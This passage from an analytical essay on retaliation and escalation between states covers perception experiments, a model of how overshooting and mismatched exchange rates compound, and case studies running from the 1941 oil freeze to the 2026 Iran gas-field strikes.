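To find out why, the researchers tested 12 more people one at a time. The motor pressed on each person's left index finger with a force between 0.5 and 2.75 newtons, and the person tried to reproduce it. When people pressed on the finger with their own right finger, they consistently pressed too hard. When they used a joystick that controlled the motor, they came much closer to the original force. Shergill and colleagues explain that the brain predicts what a movement will feel like and weakens that part of the sensation, which makes touches from outside stand out. The brain does not make this prediction when the hand acts through an unfamiliar device. They estimate that the same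 force feels about half as strong to people who generate it themselves. Two children who each say the other hit harder may therefore both be telling the truth.

The percentage error varied with the force. Compared with using the joystick, pressing directly added about half a newton at any force and also made people's responses rise more steeply as the force grew. People therefore probably overshot small forces by a larger proportion than large ones.

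### Giving, taking and predicting the reply

In experiments with money, both players can see exactly how large an act was, so misjudging its size cannot explain an imbalance in the reply. Keysar and colleagues (2008), in *Reciprocity Is Not Give and Take*, ran five experiments with the dictator game, in which one player decides alone how to divide a sum. A player can reach the same division by giving or by taking. For example, both players end up with $50 whether one gives away half of their own $100 or takes $50 from the other's $100.

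People repaid giving equally but repaid taking more selfishly, even when the outcomes were identical. They also saw giving as more generous than taking that left them with the same amount. Taking tended to escalate. The researchers ruled out the simple explanation that people react differently to gaining and losing money, and suggested that reciprocity works on an "exchange rate" set by the meaning people give an act. Two governments might therefore agree on every casualty and every dollar of damage but still disagree about what would make them even.

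The pattern may differ between cultures. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Culture and Patterns of Reciprocity*, found that Singaporeans escalated and Americans repaid in kind when the game was about taking, and that the reverse held when it was about giving. They found the same contrast in a second study with people from Hong Kong. In a third, they produced it within a single culture by changing whether participants focused on avoiding losses or making gains. This evidence is too limited to assign rates of escalation to countries, but it suggests that two sides in a dispute need not overshoot by the same amount.

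According to the University of Chicago's *Why fight?*, a later study by James VanderMeer, Keysar and others tested whether people can predict escalation. In seven experiments in public places in Chicago, more than 1,000 people could give money to someone else or take it. Participants were less likely to respond to a slight by taking more if the researchers first encouraged them to think, even with very simple questions. People expected escalation in the wrong situations because they assumed that others escalated to deter further harm, when most of those who escalated were acting on impulse. Nicholas Epley, a senior author, was struck by how hard it was to make people escalate at all. The team abandoned one experiment because nearly everyone refused to insult a stranger.

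In a 1990 study, Roy Baumeister and colleagues asked people to write about a time they had angered someone and a time someone had angered them. As victims, people tended to describe lasting harm and behaviour that made little sense. As perpetrators, they tended to describe an isolated incident with mitigating circumstances that was now over. The same people wrote both accounts, so the difference came from the role they had played. States can disagree in the same way about where an episode begins, as they could in 2019 over whether the damaged tankers and the lost drone belonged to one dispute.

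### Why these results do not measure states

The finger experiment depends on a feature of the nervous system that governments lack, since they do not physically feel the force they use. The joystick result suggests that the error shrinks when people act through a device, as states always do. Shergill's pairs also had to press back every time, whereas a government can stop.

The money experiments involved individuals playing for small sums. Governments have staff, lawyers and usually some time to think, and thinking reduced escalation in Chicago. But ministers also face voters and rivals who may demand a harsher reply, while players in the dictator games didn't have to worry about looking weak in public.

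States may still have a perception gap for other reasons. Healey and Singh (2025), in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation*, point out that most states classify their cyber operations. A proportional reply to a secret operation can therefore look unprovoked to anyone unaware of that operation. Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, argue that each rival considers its own moves acceptable and the other's treacherous. Their example is Russia's interference in the 2016 US election. According to US intelligence agencies, Vladimir Putin ordered it partly because he believed the United States was behind the Panama Papers leak and the Olympic doping scandal. Americans who did not think their country had done anything to Russia would see the interference as the first blow.

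None of this measures the gap between two governments. The example below uses the 38 per cent figure to show how an error grows, and any other figure above zero would produce the same kind of growth.

### How a steady error compounds

Suppose each side tries to match the last blow but always delivers *g* times the harm it received. After *n* replies, the original harm has been multiplied by *g* to the power *n*. If *g* is 1.38, eight replies multiply the harm by about 13. If *g* is 1.1, an error that an intelligence service would struggle to detect, the harm doubles after seven or eight replies. Even if A judges perfectly and only B overshoots by 38 per cent, eight replies multiply the harm by about 3.6.

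Healey and Singh use a similar idea from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with keeping systems stable. They call the ratio of a system's feedback to the original stimulus its "feedback gain". A small disturbance can grow when gain is high, so low gain favours stability. They also discuss lag, the time between a signal and the response to it. In cyber conflict, detecting an attack, identifying the attacker and choosing a reply can take so long that the original attacker no longer connects the reply with what it did. It may then treat the reply as the first move in a new exchange.

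A side that knew its own growth factor, *g*, could correct for it by aiming to inflict 1/*g* of the harm it felt. For a *g* of 1.38, that is about 72 per cent. The response would feel lenient to that side but would equal the blow it had received.

### When the two sides use different exchange rates

If replies alternate between domains, harm can grow even when nobody misperceives anything. Let a side's exchange rate, *r*, be the amount of kinetic harm (harm done by physical force) that it treats as equal to one unit of cyber harm. Suppose A always attacks by cyber means and B always answers with missiles.

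If A causes *c* units of cyber harm, B replies with *r*(B) × *c* units of kinetic harm. A converts this back into cyber harm by dividing by its own rate, *r*(A), so its next cyberattack is *r*(B)/*r*(A) times as large as its previous one.

Suppose B's rate is 1 and A's is 0.5. A's hackers cause 100 units of cyber harm, and B responds with 100 units of kinetic harm, which it considers equal. A thinks half a unit of kinetic harm is as bad as a whole unit of cyber harm, so it answers with 200 units of cyber harm. B then inflicts 200 units of kinetic harm, and A responds with 400 units of cyber harm. The cyber harm doubles every round even though each side is fair by its own standard. Better intelligence about the damage would not slow the escalation, because both sides already know exactly what has happened.

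The harm grows whenever *r*(B) is larger than *r*(A), which in this example means that each side gives more relative weight to the kind of harm it suffers than the other side does. If the rates were reversed, the harm would halve every round, and if they were equal, it would stay level. Kreps and Schneider's finding that Americans want less retaliation after cyberattacks therefore does not show whether the harm in an exchange would grow or shrink, because the adversary might discount cyber harm just as much, in which case the two discounts would cancel out.

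The rates can cause escalation even when they are closer together than 1 and 0.5. If each death is valued at $10 million, B would need 1.33 missile strikes to match the blackout. At $20 million, one strike does as much harm as 1.28 blackouts. If B uses the lower value and A the higher, each round multiplies the harm by 1.33 × 1.28, or about 1.7.

The effects of the perception gap and the exchange rates multiply. With rates of 1 and 0.5 and a growth factor of 1.38 on both sides, one full round multiplies the cyber harm by 2 × 1.38 × 1.38, or about 3.8. To keep the harm constant from round to round, both sides would have to multiply their replies by the same fraction, *s*, such that *s* × *s* × 3.8 equals 1. This makes *s* about 51 per cent, so each side would have to aim to inflict roughly half the harm it felt.

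### Correcting the reply to the blackout

Suppose B chooses the missile strike and A answers each strike with another cyberattack on B's grid. The table shows how large A's attacks become if neither side corrects for anything, counting the first blackout as 1.

| Full rounds | Perception gap only | Exchange rates only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 4 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 8 | 55 |

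If harm is proportional to the number of homes without power times the hours the outage lasts, an attack 3.8 times as large would cut power to the same 400,000 homes for about 23 hours instead of six. One 14.5 times as large would cut it for more than three and a half days. The real harm would probably rise faster than the length of the outage, because hospitals run out of generator fuel and water pumps stop.

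With deaths valued at $10 million, 51 per cent of B's $140 million injury is about $72 million, so the $105 million missile strike would be too large. It would be about right if B had to correct only for the perception gap, since 72 per cent of the injury is about $101 million. B could also aim its trade measures at $101 million, but it could not correct for exchange rates without knowing how A compares lost exports with a power cut. A cyberattack on A's grid would avoid the exchange-rate problem if A also kept replying in kind, but B would still face the perception gap and the legal objections.

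These corrections keep the harm steady from round to round only if A makes them too. If A does not, B has to make the whole correction itself by aiming at about 26 per cent of the harm it felt, which few governments could defend to the families of the dead. A might also discover that B halves its replies, and strike twice as hard to take advantage. If there was no perception gap or difference in rates, two sides that both aimed at 51 per cent would shrink the harm by about three quarters every round. A government that wanted to end the dispute would welcome that, but the smaller replies might do little to deter another blackout. A cautious adviser would correct by less than the model suggests unless there was some evidence about how A sees the harm.

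### Single mistakes and generous tit-for-tat

A random mistake causes a different problem from a steady error. Suppose two players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma both use tit-for-tat and have been cooperating, until one accidentally refuses to cooperate. The other refuses in the next round, the first refuses in the round after that, and they keep alternating. Nothing in the rule ends these refusals, though they do not get larger.

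The usual payoffs are 5 for refusing while the other player cooperates, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual refusal and 0 for cooperating while the other refuses. During the echo, each player alternates between 5 and 0 and so averages 2.5 a round instead of 3. Further accidents can turn the echo into mutual refusal or back into mutual cooperation. If accidents are rare but keep happening, the players spend equal time in each of the four combinations of moves, and their long-run average falls to 2.25.

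Generous tit-for-tat deals with this by sometimes ignoring a refusal. Per Molander worked out how often in 1985, and Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund later studied how well such a rule does in evolving populations of strategies. Writing *T*, *R*, *P* and *S* for the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player should forgive with a probability equal to the smaller of these two numbers:

1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*) and (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*)

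The expression on the left gives the highest chance of forgiveness at which a single deliberate refusal gains nothing. A player who refuses once gains 2 points, because it gets 5 instead of 3. If it then cooperates and the other player retaliates, it loses 3 points, because it gets 0 instead of 3. When the chance of forgiveness is one third, the expected loss is two thirds of 3, or 2 points, which cancels the gain. The expression on the right equals one half, the highest chance of forgiveness at which refusing every time scores no better than cooperating. The smaller number is one third, so a generous player lets about one refusal in three go unanswered. After an accident, two such players exchange two further refusals on average before one of them forgives.

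Forgiveness lowers a player's score against an opponent who never cooperates. The generous player averages 0.67 points a round, compared with 1 for an ordinary tit-for-tat player after the first round. The opponent averages 2.33 against the generous player. That is still less than the 3 points available from cooperating, so an opponent who cares only about its own total has no reason to exploit the generous rule. But Healey and Snyder note that rivals often want to gain more than the other side, and the opponent averages 1.67 points a round more than the generous player.

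Ignoring one reply in three can offset a steady error on average, but it does not remove the error, because the replies that do come are still too large. If each side replies two thirds of the time and overshoots by 38 per cent when it does, the expected harm falls by about 8 per cent with each reply. If the exchange rates are also 1 and 0.5, the expected harm still rises by about 70 per cent a round. Most exchanges would end quickly, but the few that lasted would be so destructive that the average would keep growing. A government should therefore make all its replies smaller if it is worried about drift, and sometimes not reply at all if it is worried about accidents.

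### Why cyber exchanges have rarely escalated

States that have attacked each other's networks for years have mostly not ended up in open conflict, as they ought to have if errors compound like this. Borghard and Lonergan (2019), in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, cite a survey of incidents between 2000 and 2014 by Brandon Valeriano and colleagues, who found that rivals usually responded only to minor incidents and that most replies were within one step of the original on a scale of severity. Borghard and Lonergan found two rare cases in which states had answered cyber operations with physical force: the US drone campaign against Islamic State's hackers in 2015 and Israel's air strike on Hamas cyber operatives in 2019. Both targets were non-state groups with little ability to hit back.

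Borghard and Lonergan give several reasons why cyber operations are poor tools for escalating. A state may have no suitable reply ready, because it must first get into the right network. Planners at US Cyber Command estimated in 2009–10 that finding and fixing a target made up the first 90 per cent of the work. Malware built for one system may do nothing to another, and a defender may need only minutes to close the gap it relies on. The effects are often limited, and a state that uses a capability can lose a source of intelligence. Most cyberattacks also do too little damage to make a military reply seem worth the risk.

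These arguments are compatible with the model, which assumes that a side can always inflict as much harm as it intends. A government that wants to inflict 138 per cent of the harm it received, but has access only to a minor network, may manage 20 per cent. This restraint depends on how hard cyberattacks are to prepare, which is changing. Healey and Snyder warn that artificial intelligence is increasing vulnerabilities and improving offensive capabilities, though Healey and Singh add that it could also help defenders write safer software and find flaws sooner.

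The survey of incidents is also too coarse to detect gradual escalation. A reply one step above the original counts as within one step, and a state could climb a whole scale through a series of such replies. An increase of 38 per cent might not even move an incident to the next step.

Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano's wargames offer more direct evidence of what people want to do. *De-escalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* (2022) describes how they gave 400 people briefing papers about a crisis between two invented nuclear-armed states, Green and Purple. Just over half the participants were students, 100 were in the military and 40 worked in government. Jensen and Valeriano varied whether participants had cyber options and whether the rival seemed to be using cyber operations, with 100 people in each of the four versions. They then asked participants for their initial preference.

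| Version | De-escalate | Reply proportionally | Escalate | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber options, rival cyber activity | 41 | 51 | 5 | 3 |
| No cyber options, rival cyber activity | 44 | 46 | 3 | 7 |
| Cyber options, no rival cyber activity | 57 | 35 | 7 | 1 |
| No cyber options, no rival cyber activity | 28 | 67 | 5 | 0 |

Only 20 of the 400 wanted to escalate. Participants with cyber options had a much stronger preference for de-escalation than those without when the rival was not using cyber operations, but there was almost no difference when it was, which is B's situation. The options did seem to moderate the responses people chose. Each participant picked three from a list, and Jensen and Valeriano added up how escalatory they were. When the rival was using cyber operations, 29 per cent of participants with cyber options scored above average, compared with 48 per cent of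 those without. Some participants replaced a military operation with a cyber one, for example by compromising enemy soldiers' personal data instead of staging a show of force with ships and aircraft.

Participants in the wargames gave only a first response to a single crisis, so the games could not show an error building up over several turns. Almost exactly half of the participants wanted to reply proportionally, but Shergill's volunteers were trying to do the same, and the force between them still rose more than tenfold. The wargame results are good evidence that people rarely set out to escalate when a crisis begins, but they provide little evidence about whether both sides would accept the same reply as proportional.

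### The dispute over persistent engagement

The disagreement about drift has practical consequences for the United States, whose Cyber Command adopted a strategy of "persistent engagement" in 2018. Under this strategy, US forces continuously disrupt adversaries' cyber operations, as close to their source as possible, instead of waiting to respond to attacks. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018), in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation*, concluded that fears that it would cause spiralling escalation were unwarranted. They thought earlier writers had concentrated on occasional crises and wars and neglected the constant competition below the level of armed conflict. Moves within that competition need not count as escalation just because they are frequent or vigorous. They and their colleague Emily Goldman also expect repeated contact to teach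 rivals where the limits are.

If rivals learn from experience, their exchange rates should move closer together, and the drift that comes from different rates should fade. Healey and Snyder doubt this because the rivals have different aims. In their view, Putin needs to destabilise the West to feel secure, Xi Jinping believes that China must steal technology and be able to threaten American infrastructure, and the United States does not want to give up its advantages. Even one government may apply several standards. The US military might regard a Chinese intrusion as acceptable spying and leave it alone, while the Justice Department indicts the people who carried it out. China may also count embarrassing stories about its leaders in the American press as hostile acts.

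Healey and Snyder propose judging the strategy by whether states' cyberattacks become fewer or less severe, and after eight years they see no obvious reduction. One of the steepest declines in attacks they know of followed sustained political pressure by the Obama administration over Chinese theft of intellectual property, not a military operation. Their test is a fair way to judge what Cyber Command promised, but a weak way to judge whether persistent engagement causes escalation, because attackers' skills and political tensions also changed over those eight years and nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without the strategy. In *A Rejoinder to Healey and Snyder*, Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett (2026) welcomed criticism as a way to make the theory more precise and noted that the theory now informs the cyber strategies of numerous countries.

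There is more agreement about the past than the dispute suggests. Healey and Singh judge that conflict has steadily intensified within cyberspace but has not yet escalated out of it. They suspect this is partly because the major cyber powers have generally avoided fighting each other by any means since the Cold War. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, similarly argue that cyber capabilities can ease tensions in one crisis and trigger escalation in another, depending on geopolitical conditions. If so, the lack of escalation in calm years is a poor guide to what would happen in a tense one.

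That record also consists mostly of cyber operations answered by other cyber operations, which don't require comparing the harm from malware with the harm from missiles. It therefore offers B little reassurance about a missile strike. In Lawfare, Fischerkeller and Harknett limit "agreed competition" to activity that stops short of armed conflict and of effects equivalent to an armed attack. B's strike would exceed that limit, and A's blackout, in which two people died, may already have exceeded it.

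## How the match was judged in real exchanges

In some exchanges, the reply differed from the offence in domain, scale or victim. These are a better guide for B than the cyber record, because the other side's next move gives some idea of how it judged the match. The five below date from 1941 to 2026.

### The oil freeze of 1941

In July 1941 Japan pressed the Vichy French authorities into letting its troops occupy southern Indochina, from which Japanese aircraft could reach British Malaya. On 26 July President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, so Japan could buy American goods only if officials released the money. Britain and the Dutch East Indies took similar steps.

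Roosevelt does not seem to have chosen a complete oil embargo. The plan allowed Japan some lower-grade oil under licence, but officials led by Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, never released the funds to pay for it. Historians disagree about when Roosevelt learned of this, but he appears to have known by early September, and he left the cut-off in place.

Neither the freeze nor the occupation involved fighting, but the freeze threatened much more. Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States, and its navy expected the stocks to last about two years, or less in a war. The occupation had moved Japanese forces closer to a possible attack, while the freeze could eventually leave those forces unable to fight anywhere, including in China. The freeze also became more harmful every day, so Japanese leaders who thought war was likely had a reason to start it early.

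The US Navy's war planners had warned in July that an embargo would probably lead Japan to attack Malaya and the Dutch East Indies fairly soon, and might bring the United States into the war. Japanese leaders saw the freeze, earlier American trade restrictions and American aid to China as parts of an attempt to encircle Japan. On 6 September they resolved to be ready for war by late October if negotiations failed.

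On 20 November Japan offered to withdraw from southern Indochina if the United States supplied oil, restored trade and stopped obstructing Japan's efforts to settle the war in China on its own terms. American officials drafted a three-month arrangement that would have supplied a little oil. Secretary of State Cordell Hull dropped it, and on 26 November asked Japan to leave China and the whole of Indochina. Japan attacked Malaya and Pearl Harbor on 7 December, Washington time.

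The freeze was not the only cause, since Japan's leaders had already agreed on 2 July, before Roosevelt acted, to advance southwards even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. The freeze may have affected the timing more than the direction. Still, Herman Kahn placed a worldwide embargo above a large conventional war on his escalation ladder, and that ranking seems less strange when the target imports most of its fuel.

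### Bombing the Hamas cyber unit in 2019

On 3 May 2019, gunfire from Gaza wounded two Israeli soldiers, and Israel replied with an air strike. Over the next two days, Palestinian groups fired almost 700 rockets and Israel hit more than 300 targets. Four Israeli civilians and about 25 Palestinians died. On 5 May, the Israeli military announced that it had stopped a Hamas cyberattack and had then bombed the building where the hackers worked. It disclosed almost nothing about the cyberattack.

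Israel's airstrike matched the cyberattack only in hitting the unit that Israel held responsible. The weapon and the domain were different. By Israel's account, its cyber defenders had stopped the attack before the aircraft struck, so any bomb would have been out of proportion to the harm done. The strike might still have been justified by the threat if the same people were preparing further attacks.

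Israel's strike on the Hamas hackers' building is one of Borghard and Lonergan's two rare cases of force used in reply to hacking, but it is a weak precedent for B firing a missile at A's hackers. The building was one of several hundred targets in a battle that had already started, whereas B's missile would be the first of the dispute. Israel would also have treated members of Hamas's armed wing as targets even if they had done no hacking. Hamas gave no public sign of seeing the strike as a separate escalation, and a truce brokered by Egypt took effect early the next morning.

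The strike did not end Hamas's hacking. In February 2020 the Israeli military said it had foiled a Hamas attempt to infect soldiers' phones through fake profiles of young women.

### Equal tariff rates in April 2025

On 2 April 2025 Trump announced a 34 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, presenting it as a response to China's own trade barriers. China matched the rate two days later. Trump told China to withdraw the matching tariff and added another 50 percentage points when it refused.

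| Dates of the announcements | New US tariff | China's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 April | 34% | 34% |
| 8 and 9 April | 84% | 84% |
| 9 and 11 April | 125% | 125% |

The American rates came on top of 20 per cent in tariffs that Trump had imposed earlier in the year over fentanyl. China had answered those with narrower duties, mainly on energy, machinery and farm products.

Equal tariff rates did not do equal harm, because the United States imported about $439 billion of goods from China in 2024 and sold it only about $143 billion. If trade had stayed the same, a 34 per cent tariff would have raised $149 billion in duties on Chinese goods but only $49 billion on American ones. China would have needed a rate of about 104 per cent to collect as much. In practice, tariffs this high stop most of the trade they cover, so raising them further makes little difference. On 11 April Chinese officials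 said that American goods no longer had a market in China at the rates then in force, and that China would ignore any further increase by the United States.

On 4 April, the day of its first matching tariff, China also began requiring licences to export seven rare-earth elements and the magnets made from them. The US Geological Survey estimated that the United States imported about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, so the harm would have looked very small by the WTO arbitrators' usual method. But China refined about nine-tenths of the world's supply, and carmakers could not easily find magnets elsewhere. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May because it had run short of magnets.

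The two governments found the tariffs easy to lower. After a weekend of talks in Geneva in May, each removed or suspended 115 percentage points. Matching rates had made escalation simple, since each side knew what number to announce next, but they also made it obvious how to reverse it. The export licences had no equivalent figure to cut. Within weeks, American officials complained that China was issuing them too slowly, Washington restricted sales of chip-design software and other products, and the two sides needed another agreement in June. In October China announced wider controls and Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff, before both leaders agreed to a one-year pause.

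### Counting missiles at Al Udeid

In June 2025 the United States joined Israel's war on Iran by attacking nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. American aircraft dropped 14 bombs weighing 30,000 pounds each. On 23 June Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, a large US air base in Qatar. Its Supreme National Security Council announced that Iran had used as many missiles as the United States had used bombs.

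Iran's comparison of its missiles with American bombs was inexact. Trump said that Iran had fired 14 missiles, while Qatari officers counted 19. The comparison also left out more than two dozen cruise missiles that a US submarine had launched at Isfahan. Each American bomb was far heavier than an Iranian warhead. Iran also fired on the territory of Qatar, which had not attacked it.

The damage was nowhere near equal. According to Fortune (2025), Trump said that the attack had harmed no Americans and done hardly any damage, and he thanked Iran for "giving us early notice". The Pentagon later confirmed that one missile had hit a dome housing communications equipment. Giving a warning makes sense if the aim is to show that one has replied, but not if it is to do as much damage as one has suffered. Firing an equal number of missiles also helps to show that one has replied.

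Americans drew different conclusions from Iran's restrained response. Trump said perhaps Iran could now move towards peace, and announced a ceasefire later that day. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, told Fortune that the restraint suggested the attacks had badly damaged Iran's ability to respond. Both interpretations fit the facts, and Panetta's could encourage another attack.

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, denied that there was any ceasefire agreement but said Iran did not intend to continue its response if Israel stopped by 4 a.m. Tehran time (MPR News, 2025). He posted this at 4.16 a.m., after the deadline, and said a final decision would come later. The wording let Iran stop without admitting it had accepted American terms. Israel and Iran accused each other of violations the next morning, but the ceasefire then largely held.

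Iran's strike on Al Udeid followed an older pattern. In Dialogue Initiatives' *The Limits of Coercion*, the political scientist Sahar Razavi explains that Iran used to signal many of its retaliatory strikes in advance so that the United States could move people and equipment. Iran did so in January 2020, after the United States killed General Qasem Soleimani. No American died in that missile attack, though doctors later diagnosed brain injuries in more than 100 soldiers. While on alert for an American response, Iranian forces mistakenly shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people aboard.

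Razavi argues that Iranian leaders came to believe their adversaries were exploiting their restraint. On 28 February 2026, eight months after the ceasefire and during negotiations, the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In Razavi's account, Iran then set out to inflict real harm instead of replying symbolically. The reply at Al Udeid may have helped end the earlier war without making another less likely.

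### South Pars and Ras Laffan

On 18 March 2026 Israel struck plants at Asaluyeh that process gas from Iran's South Pars field. Hours later, and again the next day, Iran hit Ras Laffan, the Qatari complex that liquefies gas for export. The targets were an unusually close match by industry. South Pars and Qatar's North Dome are parts of the same reservoir, the world's largest gas field.

Iran announced its targets before retaliating for the attack on the South Pars gas field. Human Rights Watch records that the Revolutionary Guards named five energy sites in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar and said they would strike them within hours. Their later statement, quoted in AFP's *Iran targets Gulf energy sites after gas field strike* (2026), called the attack on South Pars a big mistake and said that if anyone repeated it, Iran would keep attacking the energy infrastructure of its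 enemies and their allies "until it is completely destroyed".

Iran answered Israel's strike on South Pars by firing missiles at Qatar, which had not attacked the gas field. NPR's *Israel and Iran attack gas facilities in a major escalation* (2026) reported that before the missiles arrived, a Qatari spokesman condemned Israel's strike as "a dangerous and irresponsible step". Qatar called Iran's reply a violation of its sovereignty and expelled Iranian diplomats. Iran also attacked energy sites in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. The Saudi foreign minister said that what little trust there had been was shattered.

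How closely the attacks matched depends on the period over which one measures the damage. The energy strategist Shokri, writing for the Stimson Center, estimated that South Pars had lost about 100 million cubic metres a day of gas capacity, and that the loss was about 12 per cent of Iran's output. In August Iran's oil minister gave a similar figure of 95 million and expected to restore production by the end of September, according to The National's *Iran loses 95 million cubic metres of natural gas output* (2026). In Qatar, S&P Global reported that the attacks had damaged two of 14 liquefaction units and that the state company, QatarEnergy, expected repairs to take three to five years. According to the Journal of Petroleum Technology, only three manufacturers make the large gas turbines such units need.

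A tonne of liquefied gas is about 1,360 cubic metres of ordinary gas, which makes it possible to put both losses into one unit.

| | South Pars, Iran | Ras Laffan, Qatar |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity lost | 12% of gas output | 12.8 million tonnes a year, 17% of export capacity |
| Gas lost per day | About 100 million cubic metres | About 48 million cubic metres |
| Expected repair time | About six and a half months | Three to five years |
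| Gas lost before full repair | About 20 billion cubic metres | 52 to 87 billion cubic metres |

Iran lost about twice as much gas per day as Qatar, but Qatar would lose 2.5 to 4.5 times as much as Iran over the repair period. The comparison is rough because it assumes that all of Iran's capacity stayed shut until the end of September, and because the August figure may include damage from later strikes. Iran did not necessarily intend the difference, which comes partly from a turbine shortage.

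QatarEnergy expected to lose about $20 billion a year in revenue. How much of that loss to attribute to the damage depends on what would have happened otherwise, the same question that divided the WTO arbitrators in Antigua's case. Qatar had already suspended liquefied gas production on 2 March after earlier Iranian strikes, and the Strait of Hormuz was almost closed. While those conditions lasted, the company would have lost most of its sales even without the damage. For Iran, lost revenue is the wrong measure. Human Rights Watch notes that South Pars supplies 80 per cent of Iran's gas and that gas generates 79 per cent of its electricity, so the harm fell largely on people in Iran.

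The two sides also disagreed about who had struck South Pars. Trump wrote that the United States "knew nothing about this particular attack", and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Israel had acted alone. US and Israeli officials told Axios that the White House had approved the strike in advance and that it was meant to deter Iran from disrupting oil shipments (*After Tehran strikes, Trump says Israel won't attack Iran gas fields anymore*, 2026). If so, the strike was itself a cross-domain response, and it led to more damage to the energy supplies it was intended to protect.

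Trump then promised that Israel would not attack South Pars again unless Iran attacked Qatar, in which case the United States would blow up the entire field. Israel bombed a petrochemical complex that serves the field 19 days later, on 6 April, according to The New Arab's *Israel defence minister says struck Iran's largest petrochemical facility* (2026). The New Region's *Israel strikes Iran’s South Pars Field again, despite earlier Trump pledge* (2026) treated this as a second strike on South Pars, despite Trump's promise. Israel could have argued that a petrochemical plant is not a gas field, but Trump had not said exactly what his promise covered.

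Israel had already attacked the field before the March strike, although Axios described that strike as the first. Argus Media's *Iran resumes operations at Israeli-hit South Pars unit* (2025) reported that an Israeli drone strike on 14 June 2025 had damaged a gas plant, which was working again within two weeks. A few days after that strike, Iranian missiles shut Israel's oil refinery at Haifa. Iran's reply in 2025 therefore hit the same industry and a target belonging to the country that had attacked it.

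### What the other side has to believe

Iran had blocked most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz since the start of the 2026 war. On 21 March, according to QOSHE's *Understanding the Illegality of Trump’s Iran Threats* (2026), Trump threatened to "obliterate" Iran's power plants, starting with the largest, unless Iran reopened the strait. Iran threatened to reply in kind.

Eliav Lieblich, a professor of law at Tel Aviv University, explains in Just Security's *Reprisals and the Paradox of Trust* why he expects such threats to fail. He uses the word "reprisal" more loosely than the laws of war do, for any use of force that is meant to make an opponent change its behaviour, whether or not it is lawful. Call the opponent's behaviour X and the response Y. The opponent must believe that:

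- (a) it did X;
- (b) Y is an answer to X;
- (c) Y will stop if X stops.

Often the attacker hopes that a frightened public will pressure its leaders. For such cases, Lieblich adds condition (d), that the public must believe all this too. The public must also be able to change its leaders' decisions during the war.

Lieblich thinks the threat to the power plants failed every condition. The United States treated the closure of the strait as X, but Iran regarded it as its own Y, an answer to the attack of 28 February, so it could not accept (a). Iran had reason to doubt (b), because American war aims were unclear and Trump had also called for regime change. It could not rely on (c) if it expected to be attacked for as long as the regime survived. The Iranian government had also cut off the internet and controlled the news, which made (d) unlikely. Israelis had similar doubts about Iran. They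 did not connect particular Iranian missiles with particular Israeli strikes, and many believed Iran wanted to destroy their country whatever Israel did.

A dispute about who started an exchange can keep it going even if both sides match each other perfectly. Suppose A and B take turns to strike, A goes first, and every blow does one unit of harm. B counts from A's first blow, so it thinks they are even after each of its own replies. A leaves out its first blow, perhaps because it sees that blow as an answer to something older, and counts from B's reply, so it thinks they are even only after it strikes again. After every blow, one side believes it is still owed a blow. The exchange therefore has no point at which both sides would stop, although the harm per blow does not grow as it does when each side overestimates what it has suffered.

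Lieblich's case is stronger on (c) than on (a). Iran could understand what Trump wanted it to do without accepting the American account of the war. A government can know which act its opponent objects to, deny that the act was wrong, and still stop if stopping would bring relief. It is much less likely to stop if it expects the bombing to continue anyway. Lieblich infers Iranian beliefs from public positions and the history of the conflict, and he says "probably" or "likely" where he has no direct evidence.

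His paradox is that reprisals need trust, but enemies who trusted each other that much would probably not be fighting this kind of war. He may be overestimating how much trust is needed, since Iran and the United States stopped attacking each other in June 2025 without trusting each other.

### The conditions in the five exchanges

Iran's strike on Al Udeid probably worked better because both the strike and the US raid before it were easy to finish. The United States had announced its raid and completed it in one night, so Iran did not need to make the United States give anything up. Iran said it fired the missiles in response to the raid, which satisfied (b), and that it would stop its own operations if Israel stopped, which helped with (c). The end of the fighting did not depend on public pressure, so (d) hardly mattered.

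In 1941 the American demand concerned a continuing occupation, and (c) was the main problem. Japan's offer of 20 November shows that its leaders connected the freeze with Indochina. But they could not be confident that leaving southern Indochina would restore the oil supply, because the United States also objected to the war in China. Japan also asked for more than the end of the freeze, so the two governments were no longer discussing the same X.

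China and the United States came closer to meeting the conditions with their tariffs. Each published its rates and gave reasons, and each could remove its tariff the same day the other did. They disagreed about who began, since Trump called his first tariff reciprocal and China called it the first offence. They still reached an agreement in Geneva, which suggests that agreeing on who began matters less when both sides can see and reverse each other's measures.

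Lieblich is concerned with force that works by changing the enemy's mind, so the conditions hardly apply to the bombing of the Hamas cyber unit. Israel destroyed a building that it believed Hamas was using, and that could weaken Hamas even if nobody in Gaza connected the bombing with the hacking.

The strike on Ras Laffan failed (a) because Qatar had done nothing to South Pars that it could stop doing. Iran might have hoped that Qatar would press Washington to restrain Israel, and that partly happened. After the first missiles, Qatari officials called senior Americans and demanded to know whether they had known about the Israeli strike. Trump made his promise within hours of those calls. Pressure through a third party can therefore produce a quick result, but this one did not last, because the people Iran had persuaded either could not fully control the attacker or chose not to.

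### How replies ended in the later war

Neither Trump's threats nor the ceasefire of 7 April reopened the strait. On 13 April the United States began blockading ships bound for Iranian ports, a move the House of Commons Library calls a counter-blockade. Each side then made ending its blockade conditional on the other ending its own.

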